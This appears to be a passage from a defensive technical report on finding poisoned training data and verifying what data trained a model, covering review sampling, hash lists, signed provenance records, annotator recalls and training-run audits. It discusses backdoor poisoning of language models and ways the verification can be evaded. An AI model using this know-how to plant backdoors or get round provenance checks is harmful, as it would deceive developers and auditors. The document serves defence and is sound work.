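A customer who reviews only a sample of a batch can estimate the chance of finding any poison in it. Suppose reviewers examine a random share *f* of the batch, each reviewer recognises a bad record with probability *r*, and there are *k* bad records. The reviewers find any particular bad record with probability *f* × *r*, so they miss all of them with probability:

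P(all missed) ≈ (1 − *fr*)^*k*

If reviewers examine 1 per cent of a batch that contains 250 bad records and recognise every bad record they see, the probability that they miss all 250 is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent. If they recognise only one in five of the bad records they see, the probability rises to 0.998^250, or about 61 per cent.

| Share reviewed | Bad records in the batch | All missed if *r* = 1 | All missed if *r* = 0.2 | All missed if *r* = 0.05 |
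|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 82% | 95% |
| 1% | 250 | 8% | 61% | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 61% |
| 10% | 250 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 29% |

The formula does not include the total size of the batch, but that size determines how many records the customer has to read. Reviewing 1 per cent of 100,000 emails means reading 1,000 of them, and reviewing 1 per cent of ten million means reading 100,000. An attacker who needs a fixed number of bad records therefore benefits from large batches, because a customer with a fixed budget can review only a smaller share of them.

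The value of *r* is hard to know in advance. The guardrail models in the agent experiment recognised between 0 and 7.8 per cent of the poisoned shop traces, and a trained person might do better. For number lists that carry a preference for owls, *r* is close to zero, so reading the whole batch would not help.

The formula also assumes that reviewers have the same independent chance of recognising each bad record. One attacker's records probably resemble one another, so a reviewer who overlooks the first may overlook all of them. Suppose *r* is 0.4 for half of all attacks and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.2, but with 250 bad records and 1 per cent of records reviewed, the chance of missing every bad record rises from 61 to about 68 per cent.

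Deleting the bad records that reviewers find also leaves most of the others. With 250 bad records, a 10 per cent review and *r* = 0.2, reviewers would find about five on average. Deleting those five would leave 245, more than enough to create a backdoor in the shop experiment.

Automatic screening can cover the whole batch, but false alarms become the main difficulty. Suppose a customer has 4,000 clean shop traces and 200 poisoned ones, and screens them with the guardrail model that caught the most poison. It would correctly flag about 16 traces and wrongly flag about 2,070, so only about one warning in 130 would be right. Deleting everything flagged would remove about half the clean data and leave about 184 poisoned traces.

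### Why lists of known-bad hashes do not help

Hash lists can detect malicious packages and known abuse images because identical copies of the same files keep reappearing. Poisoned training data may not recur as identical copies, so hash lists can miss it.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data from websites. It generates a new document for every request. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and 98 per cent were unique. Three of the researchers then checked a sample of 322 documents by hand and found errors, such as invented facts or broken program logic, in 219.

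Every error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses. The passages that recurred were harmless, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. A list of hashes from these documents would therefore match only exact copies of documents that somebody had already collected. A list of the recurring phrases would be worse, because it would match a lot of ordinary code. They also tested a program that looked for invented names by comparing them with a reference list of real code, and it wrongly flagged 61.5 per cent of genuine names.

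A malicious annotator can also evade hash lists, because two invented answers to the same question have different hashes even if both serve the same purpose. Hash lists still work against careless attackers who reuse material. One home-made trap for web crawlers in the study served the same pages repeatedly, so 179 archived captures contained only 55 different documents.

Filters that examine the content did little better at telling poisoned data from ordinary data. A public set of filters for programming data kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95 per cent of ordinary GitHub code. These filters check features such as line length and duplication, but not whether a program works. Pass rates for 2,000 poisoned preference examples from Rando and Tramèr's attack differed from those for their clean originals by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned examples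 passed more often.

Some of Poison Fountain's output has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive stores a hash for each page, and the researchers checked their downloaded copies against these hashes. The hashes matched, so the copies were exactly what the service had sent. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain then passed the programming filters.

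Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so its effect on model behaviour is unknown. Faulty code on its own also differs from a backdoor with a chosen trigger.

### What provenance still adds

The researchers found Poison Fountain's pages in Common Crawl by web address, which the archive records for each page. A developer can likewise exclude all pages from a known address without recognising the errors in them. People had disclosed the addresses on Reddit, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch for such disclosures. But filtering by address misses unknown addresses, and other website owners can forward Poison Fountain's output through their own sites.

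For labelled data, the equivalent of the web address is the annotator, subcontractor or tool that produced a record. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 emails, and one annotator who handled 2,000 of them produced all 250 bad labels. A review of 10 per cent of the batch finds five of the bad labels. If the provenance records trace all five to the same annotator, the customer has strong reason to suspect that person, who handled only 2 per cent of the batch. Removing that annotator's 2,000 emails also removes the 245 bad labels that the review didn't find. Without the records, the customer would have to discard or recheck the whole batch.

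The bad labels in this example are easier to trace because the attacker used one account. If the attacker had spread them over 50 rented accounts, with five in each, the five that were discovered would probably trace back to five different people. The customer might still connect the accounts through records of the subcontractor, time or device, but would have to remove more good data to be confident of removing the bad.

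Provenance can also help when the model's behaviour is the first sign of poisoning. A developer who has discovered the trigger can retrain the model without one supplier's data and see whether the backdoor disappears. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide the effect of one label, but it is unlikely to hide a fall in attack success from 97 per cent to zero. Repeating this test for each supplier could be affordable for a small fine-tuning run, but would be far too expensive for a large pretraining run.

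Removing the suspect data and training further on clean data may not repair the affected model. Boisvert and colleagues tried further training on models with a very strong backdoor, created by poisoning a quarter to a half of the training data. After training on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In such a case, the developer would have to return to a copy of the model from before the bad batch and repeat the training without it.

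## A provenance record for one vendor delivery

A customer can remove a dishonest annotator's work from a dataset only if it knows which records that person produced and where those records went afterwards. This section uses an invented delivery to show what that would take. A model developer buys 100,000 preference comparisons from a labelling vendor that assigned 400 annotators to the project, and later learns that one of them was a fraud. No vendor appears to supply data in exactly the form described here, but most of the steps in the example follow a published standard or official guidance.

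The most detailed guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA wrote in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run AI systems, including government departments and defence contractors. The agencies recommend digital signatures for data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses preference comparisons to train models. They do not specify which details to record about each label or how to store them, so the example has to fill these in.

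### One comparison and its fields

The record for each comparison contains the annotator's choice and the details of how it came about.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 41207 | Labelling software |
| Prompt source | Item 8812 of the customer's third prompt set | Customer |
| Prompt | "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" | Customer |
| Answer A | Full text, from the customer's model 7.1 | Customer |
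| Answer B | Full text, from the customer's model 7.2 | Customer |
| Label | B is better | Annotator |
| Annotator | `a-7c41` | Labelling software, from the account |
| Instructions | Version 4, with the SHA-256 value of the file | Labelling software |
| Tool | Version 2.8.1 | Labelling software |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 167 seconds from opening to submission | Labelling software |
| Review | Confirmed by reviewer `r-09` | Reviewer |
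| AI assistance | None declared | Annotator |
| Random value | 32 random bytes, so that nobody can guess the label from the hash | Labelling software |

The last column shows how far to trust each value. The software records the time and the instruction version automatically, so an annotator cannot easily misstate them. "None declared" relies on the annotator's word, and the record would look the same if the annotator had copied a chatbot's choice. Asking is still useful because some annotators will admit to using a chatbot, and the customer can then test whether their labels differ from the rest. But if the vendor dismisses everyone who admits it, annotators will soon stop admitting it.

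A random code for each annotator is safer than a hash of their email address, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Using a different code for each customer also prevents two customers from combining their data to follow one person's work, but they then depend on the vendor to tell them if the same fraud affected both. The vendor withholds the exact time of day because it would show when each person works. The customer gets the date and the number of seconds taken, which are enough to spot someone who answers implausibly fast.

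### Giving every record one possible hash

The vendor and the customer will probably store the record in different programs, which may write its fields in a different order. Here are two versions of a shortened record in JSON, a common text format for data:

- `{"label": "B", "annotator": "a-7c41"}`
- `{"annotator":"a-7c41","label":"B"}`

They contain the same information but different bytes, so they have different SHA-256 values. A customer whose database reordered the fields would get a false alarm for every record.

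The solution is canonical serialisation, a set of fixed rules for turning a record into bytes. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, sets these rules for JSON. A program that follows it sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them, and writes numbers and special characters in a standard form (1.0 becomes 1, for example). Both versions above then become the second one, so their hashes match.

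The rules keep list items in their original order. This matters for preference data because, if the vendor stored the two answers as a list, swapping them would reverse the meaning of the label. The rules also preserve some invisible differences. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and RFC 8785 treats these as different text. The vendor and customer therefore have to agree whether to leave the text alone or convert it to one form before hashing.

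The vendor also hashes the delivery file as is. This does not require canonical serialisation, because the file should arrive with the same bytes. The canonical form becomes useful later, when the customer wants to check a single record that has moved from the file to a database.

### The manifest and the Merkle tree

The vendor's software next writes a manifest with the identifier and hash of every record. At 32 bytes each, the 100,000 hashes take up 3.2 megabytes. The vendor could sign the manifest and stop there, but it can also combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single value called the root. With four records, this works as follows:

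1. The software hashes each record, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the result to get h12. It does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. It joins h12 to h34 and hashes the result to get the root.

A change to any record changes the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the vendor sends it together with h4 and h12. The recipient hashes the record to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34. The recipient then combines h34 with h12 and compares the result with the signed root. The recipient does not see the other three records.

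Each level of the tree halves the number of values. A tree for 100,000 records needs 17 levels, because 16 levels can hold only 2^16 = 65,536 records and 17 can hold 131,072. The proof for one record contains one hash per level, or 17 × 32 = 544 bytes. If a level has an odd number of values, the software adds a padding value. It should also put one prefix before each record and a different one before each joined pair, as the specification for public logs of website certificates requires. Otherwise somebody could present a joined pair of hashes as a record.

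The customer has the whole batch and can recalculate the root directly. The short proofs are more useful to outsiders, such as an auditor, who can check one disputed comparison against the vendor's root without receiving the other 99,999. Correcting a record also takes little computation. Gan and Ghodsi point out that the software has to recalculate only the path from the changed item to the root, which here means the record's own hash and 17 others.

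### Describing the batch as a whole

The records do not explain what the batch is for or who should avoid using it. Several published formats cover such information.

Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset. It lists the files, optionally with their hashes, and describes what each column contains, so that a program can load the data. An extension has fields for the annotation instructions, the labelling platform, the number of annotations per item and the annotators' demographics. These fields cover labelling in more detail than the G7 list does, but they describe the dataset as a whole and not each label.

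A datasheet is a document for people to read. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that dataset creators answer a standard list of questions, including who collected the data, how much those people were paid and which uses would be unsuitable. In this delivery, the vendor could use a datasheet to explain limitations that the record's fields would not reveal. For example, most of its annotators might live in Britain, so their preferences about answers to tenants may not suit other countries.

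The Data & Trust Alliance, an association of large companies, took a more commercial approach. It proposed eight standards in November 2023 and condensed them into 22 fields in three groups the following year, according to CMSWire. In Help Net Security's interview *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), the Alliance's representative said that practitioners from 15 industries refined the fields in more than 150 sessions. They kept only what they considered essential for establishing where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether a company may legally use it.

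IBM helped write these standards and tested them on its own process for approving datasets. It reported that approval took 58 per cent less time for data from other companies and 62 per cent less for its own. These figures are not independent, and they measure how quickly datasets were approved, not whether the paperwork was accurate.

OASIS, a standards organisation, took over the work in 2025. The proposers included the NSA, Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. OASIS's *Call for Participation* (2025) set a target of late 2025 for the finished standard, but the committee did not approve a first draft until May 2026, with six votes where it needed five (OASIS, 2026). OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June for public comments, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

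According to the committee's charter, the standard covers databases, tables and columns. A column tag could show that the vendor's annotators produced the label column, but not that `a-7c41` produced the label in row 41,207. The vendor therefore attaches one of these descriptions to the batch and keeps the annotator's code in each record. The charter also excludes tags for misinformation and leaves that judgement to the data's users.

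### Signing the delivery

The vendor then signs a statement in the in-toto format. It contains:

- the batch number and the number of records
- the Merkle root and the hash of the delivery file
- the hashes of the instructions and of the batch description
- the share of records that a reviewer checked, here 10 per cent
- the vendor's certification that it knows of no compromised data in the batch

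The certification follows advice from the NSA and its partners that customers strongly consider requiring one. The word "knows" limits the certification's value, because a vendor that never looks for fraud can truthfully sign it. The customer should therefore also ask the vendor to list the checks it carried out.

The agencies recommend signature methods that can withstand quantum computers, which may one day be able to forge today's common signatures. NIST published the first such standards in 2024. The new signatures are a few kilobytes each, compared with less than a hundred bytes for current ones, but the added size hardly matters when one signature covers 100,000 records.

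The customer can check the signature again years later, whereas an encrypted connection would protect the file only until it arrived. Similarly, a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes signing data from network equipment because the data may pass through several systems with no secure link back to its source.

### Checks on receipt

The customer should finish its checks before the batch reaches any system that trains models. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate for this purpose. It examines the signed claims about an incoming dataset, model or package and then admits it, blocks it or puts it in quarantine, with a record of the reasons. In the example, the gate applies the following checks in order:

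| Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the public key in the contract | Reject the batch |
| The file's hash and the recalculated root match the signed values | Reject the batch and ask for it again |
| There are 100,000 records and no identifier appears twice | Reject the batch and ask for a corrected one |
| Every record refers to instructions that the customer issued | Quarantine the records that do not |
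| No annotator answers implausibly fast or nearly always picks the first answer | Quarantine that annotator's records |
| A second annotator agrees with most labels in a random sample | Quarantine the batch until somebody explains the disagreement |

The customer checks the signature first so that its programs never open a file from an unknown sender. If one of the first three checks fails, the customer can simply reject the file, because the vendor can easily send it again. The last three checks may fail for innocent reasons. For example, a very fast annotator may have received several easy comparisons in a row, and two careful people can prefer different answers. The customer can estimate how large the random sample should be from the number of bad records it is prepared to miss, using the same formula as for poisoned data.

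Quarantining the doubtful records seems to conflict with the government guidance, which advises against storing suspicious data. But deleting them would destroy the evidence the customer needs to question the vendor. Keeping them in separate storage that no training program can read would satisfy the purpose of the advice, if not its exact wording.

When a batch passes, the customer adds its own signature, as the agencies recommend for any dataset when it enters the organisation. The signature records what the customer accepted and when. It also protects the vendor if the customer later damages the data and blames the delivery.

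Tan and colleagues had not yet tested their gate when they published the proposal. They planned to measure how often it would quarantine harmless files and how much work that would create for staff. These two things could well determine whether anybody uses the gate, since engineers tend to switch off a check that often stops them needlessly.

### Following the records into training

The customer now filters the batch, sets some of it aside for testing and mixes the rest with comparisons from other suppliers. Each step produces another signed statement with the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs.

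| Step | Input | Output | Also in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100,000 records | 95,000 | Program version, and the reason for each of the 5,000 removals |
| Split | 95,000 | 90,000 for training, 5,000 for testing | How the program chose them |
| First mixture | 90,000, plus 210,000 from elsewhere | 300,000 | The other suppliers' batches |
| Second mixture | 20,000 of the 90,000, plus 80,000 from elsewhere | 100,000 | The other suppliers' batches |
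| Training | First mixture | Reward model 1 | Training program and settings |
| Training | Second mixture | Reward model 2 | Training program and settings |
| Training | Scores from reward model 1 | Assistant | Training program and settings |

W3C's *PROV-DM*, a general model for provenance, provides a vocabulary for such statements, covering things, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or organisations responsible. Here the two versions of the batch are things, filtering is the activity that connects them, and the engineer who ran the filter is the person responsible. The NSA and its partners also recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing about bills of materials for AI, suggests recording a dataset's details straight after preprocessing and making further records at training, at deployment and whenever the data or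 the model changes.

The records must keep their identifiers throughout. If the filter deletes a phone number from a prompt, the record's hash changes. The customer therefore stores the edited record as a new entry, as the agencies advise for lasting changes, and includes the old hash in it. Without that link, anyone tracing the record later would lose it at this step.

If two annotators judged the same pair of answers and the duplicate filter kept only one of their records, the customer needs to know which record it dropped. The record it kept may turn out to be fraudulent, and the customer will then want the other one back.

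Existing tools can handle part of this. Hugging Face stores datasets in Git repositories, so every version has a commit hash that a training script can use to request it. DVC, an open-source tool for data versioning, keeps the data outside Git and puts a small text file with the data's hash in Git. Both make it easy to establish later which version a model used, if the engineer specified one. Safronov and colleagues note that DVC tracks lineage but does not make it verifiable, because it does not require signatures.

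DVC also identifies files by MD5, which is weak against a dishonest vendor because the vendor creates the files. The customer should therefore also keep the SHA-256 values from the signed manifest.

### The cost of checking during training

The NSA and its partners also advise the customer to abort a training run and audit the whole database if the stored data fails its signature check at the start of the run. The check is quick for a batch of this size. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash a model of about 8.6 gigabytes, or at least 330 megabytes per second. At that rate, if the average comparison takes up 4 kilobytes, hashing the whole batch of 400 megabytes takes little more than a second.

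The overhead becomes noticeable when the customer checks every record each time it loads the data. Gan and Ghodsi measured the overhead on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, which they loaded in groups of 32.

| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loading time spent on checks, ordinary processor | 41% | 76% |
| Share of loading time spent on checks, Sentry on a graphics processor | 13% | 5% |
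| Extra storage for the hashes and supplier codes | 6.5% | 5% |

Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 lengthened the checks by only about 15 per cent. Verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

The Sentry system has to handle data that the training program has shuffled, so it uses a lattice hash, which turns each record's hash into a row of numbers and adds up the rows. The total is the same in any order. A Merkle root would be awkward because it depends on the order of the records. Sentry keeps one running total for each supplier and compares it with the total that the supplier signed. If the customer has removed 5,000 records, they can subtract those records' hashes from the signed total instead of starting again.

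A customer who buys labels would have to adapt the system in several ways:

- **Coverage.** As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash covers the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and the label sits beside it. For preference comparisons the label is what the customer paid for, so the hash has to include it.
- **Timing.** The totals are complete only after the program has loaded the whole dataset. By then the model has already trained on every record once, and the customer would have to discard that work if the check failed.
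- **Length.** Sentry's totals are 64 bytes long. The researchers who formalised lattice hashing in 2019 used about 2 kilobytes, because an attacker who can choose many records can look for a combination that adds up to the right total. The shorter version is probably adequate against accidents, but less so against a determined supplier.

Checking the stored files once before each run avoids the last two problems and uses fewer resources. The continuous check is worth the extra resources mainly where somebody could alter the data after that check and before the training program reads it.

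### Recalling one annotator's work

In September the vendor discovers that the owner of account `a-7c41` rented it to somebody who copied a chatbot's choices. The vendor sends a signed notice with the code, the batch number and the reason. The notice omits the person's name, which the customer does not need.

The customer's database first finds the 1,200 records with that code. It then follows their identifiers through the signed statements and lists every dataset that contains them and every model trained on those datasets.

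| Where the 1,200 records went | Number | Share of that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 60 | – |
| Test set | 60 | 1.2% |
| First mixture | 1,080 | 0.36% |
| Second mixture, which reuses some of the same records | 240 | 0.24% |

| Model | Connection with the records |
|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | Trained on the first mixture |
| Reward model 2 | Trained on the second mixture |
| Assistant | Trained on scores from reward model 1 |

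The assistant never received any of the labels directly, and a search of only its own training data would have missed it. The test set is also easy to overlook. If all 60 of its labels are wrong, every accuracy figure the customer measured with it could be off by up to 1.2 percentage points.

The checks on receipt could not have caught this fraud. At 167 seconds each, 1,200 comparisons take about 56 hours, which is a normal amount of work for a few weeks. The annotator completed nearly five times the average of 250 tasks, but so do many honest people who work full time.

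The query shows where the labels went but not how much harm they did. To estimate the harm, the customer can have other annotators repeat a sample of the 1,200 comparisons. If the new annotators agree with the suspect labels about as often as they agree with one another, the customer may drop the records from future training and keep using the present models. If the labels look random, the effect on a mixture of 300,000 is probably small. If they seem to favour answers with a particular feature, the customer has more reason to worry, because in some experiments a few hundred chosen examples were enough to create a backdoor. Retraining a reward model usually takes much less compute than retraining the assistant, so the customer might start there to see whether the scores change.

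The recall also covers the reviewers, who checked about 120 of the 1,200 records. If reviewer `r-09` confirmed nearly all of those 120 and other annotators now reject many of them, the customer should check the reviewer's other work.

The annotator codes identify accounts, not people. If the same person rented three other accounts, the query finds only the first, and only the vendor can look for the others in its payment and login records. A vendor might be tempted to report fewer accounts than it found, because the customer may refuse to pay for recalled labels.

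After the recall, the customer makes a second version of the batch with 98,800 records and a new root. The customer keeps the old root and manifest because the existing models still refer to them.

An annotator's request that the vendor erase personal data is harder to handle. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that allows only additions, though they acknowledge that a company may need to delete old material. One way to reconcile the two is to put only the hashes in the permanent database and store the records separately. The vendor can then delete the entry that links `a-7c41` to a person, and the customer can delete a whole record if necessary, without changing the root. After deleting that entry, the vendor could no longer investigate that person's work.

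### Which measures to adopt first

No published study seems to compare the costs of all these measures, so the order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is a rough estimate for a delivery of this size.

| Measure | Cost | Integrity | Provenance | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer hashes the file on arrival | Seconds of computing | From arrival | No | No |
| Vendor signs a manifest or Merkle root | A few days of programming, once | From signing | Which company released the batch | No |
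| Customer pins dataset versions | Little, with existing tools | Inside the customer's systems | Which version each model used | No |
| Vendor writes a datasheet or Croissant file | A few hours per batch | Only if it includes hashes | As declared by the vendor | No |
| Each record has an annotator code, instruction version and time | Changes to the labelling software, and privacy safeguards | No | Which account produced each label, and how | Helps to find related errors |
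| Every processing step has a signed statement | Changes to all the customer's data programs | Between steps | Where each record went | No |
| A second annotator repeats 10 per cent of the labels | About 10 per cent of the labelling price | No | No | Yes, for the sample |

The first two take so little work that a customer has little reason to go without them. Annotator codes should probably come before signed processing steps. If the code stays in each record, an engineer can search the existing datasets for `a-7c41` even where nobody signed anything, although the search may miss edited or renamed copies. With signed steps but no annotator codes, the customer could trace the batch to every affected model but would have to recall all 100,000 comparisons to remove 1,200.

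The second labels cost the most and are the only measure that directly tests whether the labels are right. At $5 per comparison, for example, repeating 10,000 would cost $50,000. A customer who also records annotator codes can use that money better by repeating at least a few comparisons from every annotator instead of drawing the whole sample at random. With 400 annotators, that allows 25 repeated comparisons each, which is enough to notice someone who answers at random but not someone who copies a good chatbot.

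## Connecting a dataset to the model trained on it

A vendor's signature can prove that a file of 100,000 comparisons is the one the vendor delivered. If a developer publishes that file with a model, an outsider still can't tell whether the developer trained the model on it. The weights contain no list of the training records, so the evidence has to come from the training process.

### Why rebuilding is harder for a model

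For software with a reproducible build, the outsider could rebuild the program and compare hashes. The equivalent for a model is to repeat the training, which costs far more. The non-profit research institute Ai2 estimated that training its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

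Repeating a training run would probably not produce an exactly matching model, because rounding differs between runs. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct calculation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it on other hardware.

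Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the order of every calculation. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a language model trained this way, with a fixed order for the sums inside each processor, the assignment of data to machines and the communication between them. Gensyn says that anyone can replay any training step on a single piece of commodity hardware and get the exact published result. It released the data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), so different people could check different parts of the run.

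Most commercial developers would not release these files. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes that developers would probably refuse to show a verifier their data, weights and settings.

### What outsiders can check in Olmo

Ai2 publishes the training data, code and checkpoints of its Olmo language models. For the first of them, in 2024, it released a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps and a tool that shows which text the model received at each step. A researcher can load the checkpoint for step 5,000, train it on the published text up to step 6,000 and compare the result with Ai2's own checkpoint. Rounding will cause small differences, but a large one would suggest that the published data, code or checkpoint is not what Ai2 used.

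The checkpoints also let researchers test how a particular dataset affects the model. They can take a checkpoint from before fine-tuning, fine-tune it once with the dataset and once without, and compare the two resulting models. This is practical because fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing power of the whole training run.

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 introduced in 2025, searches several trillion tokens of training text for passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. In a few seconds, it picks out the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them.

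Suppose the model tells a tenant, "Your landlord must return the deposit within ten days", and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence on a housing charity's website. The match shows that the sentence was in the published training data, but not that the model learned the rule from that page. Hundreds of other pages may say the same thing in different words, so the model might have given the same answer without it. The model may also have learned a fact from a page that OLMoTrace doesn't show, such as one in another language. Ai2's paper on the tool warns against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

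Text matching is even less useful for labels. Training on the judgement "B is better" makes some answers more likely, but those words never appear in the answers. Measuring the labels' effect requires comparing models trained with and without them.

### Signed statements from the training pipeline

If the data must stay private, the developer's training pipeline can sign a statement about what it did:

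1. Before training, the pipeline hashes the dataset, the code, the settings and the starting weights.
2. It trains the model.
3. It hashes the finished weights and signs a statement that links all these values.
4. An outsider compares the model's hash with the one in the statement, and the dataset's hash with the one the vendor signed.

Tan and colleagues would also record the software environment, the type of processor, the start and end times and a hash of the training log. The scheme has not yet been tested on any model, but the overhead is probably small because hashing takes little time.

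The outsider has to trust whoever controls the pipeline. A dishonest developer could hash the vendor's dataset, train on a different one and sign the statement anyway. The signature would be valid, and both hashes would match.

Secure hardware makes this kind of lie harder. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. The processor signs a hash of the program with a key that the manufacturer built in, so an outsider can check that the approved training program produced the statement. Somebody still has to read that program to make sure it cannot load extra data.

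*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that protected hardware added 3 to 6 per cent to the running time. Only the software that selects and records the data was in the protected area, and the paper does not name the trained model or give its size.

The outsider now has to trust both the chip manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to extract signing keys from some of these processors. A cloud customer may consider such an attack unlikely, but it is a more serious concern here because the developer under suspicion may own the server.

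### Re-running parts of the training

Another approach is to let a trusted verifier inspect the training run and repeat parts of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early version, in which the verifier checks hashed batches of data between saved checkpoints. Choi and colleagues developed the idea into what they call proof of training data. It works as follows:

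1. The developer hashes every record and combines the hashes with a random number. The result determines the random starting weights and the order of the records.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and recalculates the starting weights and the order.
4. The verifier tests each checkpoint for traces of the records that the model should have just seen.
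5. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results.

The first step prevents a developer from training on one dataset and then designing another that would lead to the same weights. Changing a single record reorders all the others, so the saved checkpoints would no longer match the order.

The fourth step relies on models' tendency to remember recent records best. For each record, the verifier calculates:

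memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this record

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. A record's score is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that record, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. The score normally jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record, then falls slowly. If the scores of many records in a segment don't jump, the developer may have skipped those records or invented the checkpoint.

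Choi and colleagues tested 1 per cent of the records in each segment, which took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. Repeating any segments takes additional computation. They simulated attacks on a model with 124 million parameters and examined memorisation in models with up to 1 billion.

Repeating a training segment can reveal undeclared data, which memorisation tests cannot find because the verifier does not know which records to test. In one experiment the researchers secretly added 5 per cent more text, taken from GitHub, to a single segment, and the repeated training produced noticeably different weights. The segment contained about 490 million tokens and the addition roughly 25 million, about sixty times as many as the 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted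 with small additions.

Exact replay removes part of this difficulty, because even one extra record would change the result. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies it to companies that fine-tune models for customers. The auditor replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. Training the largest model took 5.48 seconds per step, with a checkpoint saved every five steps, so replaying one interval at that speed takes about half a minute. The company has to commit to the starting model, the data and the checkpoints in advance. When the researchers left out the commitment to the starting model, a company could replace that model without detection.

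The verifier can still detect an extra record only if it repeats the segment that used it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) chooses segments at random after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. If the trainer fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of detection is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, the same calculation as for reviewers who sample a batch.

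If the trainer tampered with 10 per cent of the segments, repeating 29 gives the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. But if the trainer tampered with only one of 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat 950 for the same chance. A backdoor planted early in training might fade before the end, so it makes sense for the verifier to always repeat the last few segments.

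Nguyen and colleagues also tried to avoid the repeated training by comparing statistics from the trainer's run with those from the verifier's own run. A trainer who copied genuine statistics into a fabricated run passed every statistical test they tried. The method also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one full training run, mostly for the verifier's own run. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters.

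All these methods require the developer to trust the verifier with confidential material. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use an isolated computer cluster that both trust, and that only hashes would otherwise leave the developer's premises. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training and the developer cannot hash them in advance. Developers often use preference labels in this kind of training, so the method would leave out part of a typical assistant's training history.

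### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an outsider that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, where the small number of trained weights keeps the calculation manageable. For each training step:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the weights, the data and the intermediate results. These are short values that reveal nothing but prevent the developer from changing the numbers later.
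2. The developer's program expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials.
3. The program calculates both sides of each equation at a random point that the developer cannot choose.
4. The outsider's program checks that the two sides are equal and agree with the commitments.

If the developer cheated, the two sides are different polynomials. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree *d* can be equal at no more than *d* points, and there are about 2^254 points to choose from. The chance that a false result passes is therefore negligible.

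The table shows how long one graphics processor takes to run a training step on a single example, for the fastest and slowest of the six models tested.

| Model | Commitments | Proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 156 seconds | 122 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 554 seconds | 249 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

At these speeds, proving one pass through 10,000 written demonstrations would take about 32 days for the smaller model and 93 days for the larger one. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on that many examples usually takes hours.

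The outsider has to trust only the proof software and the mathematics behind it, not the developer, a verifier or a chip manufacturer. But the proofs by Liao and colleagues cover the arithmetic of each step, not the origin of the examples, so a developer could fine-tune on undeclared data and still produce a valid proof.

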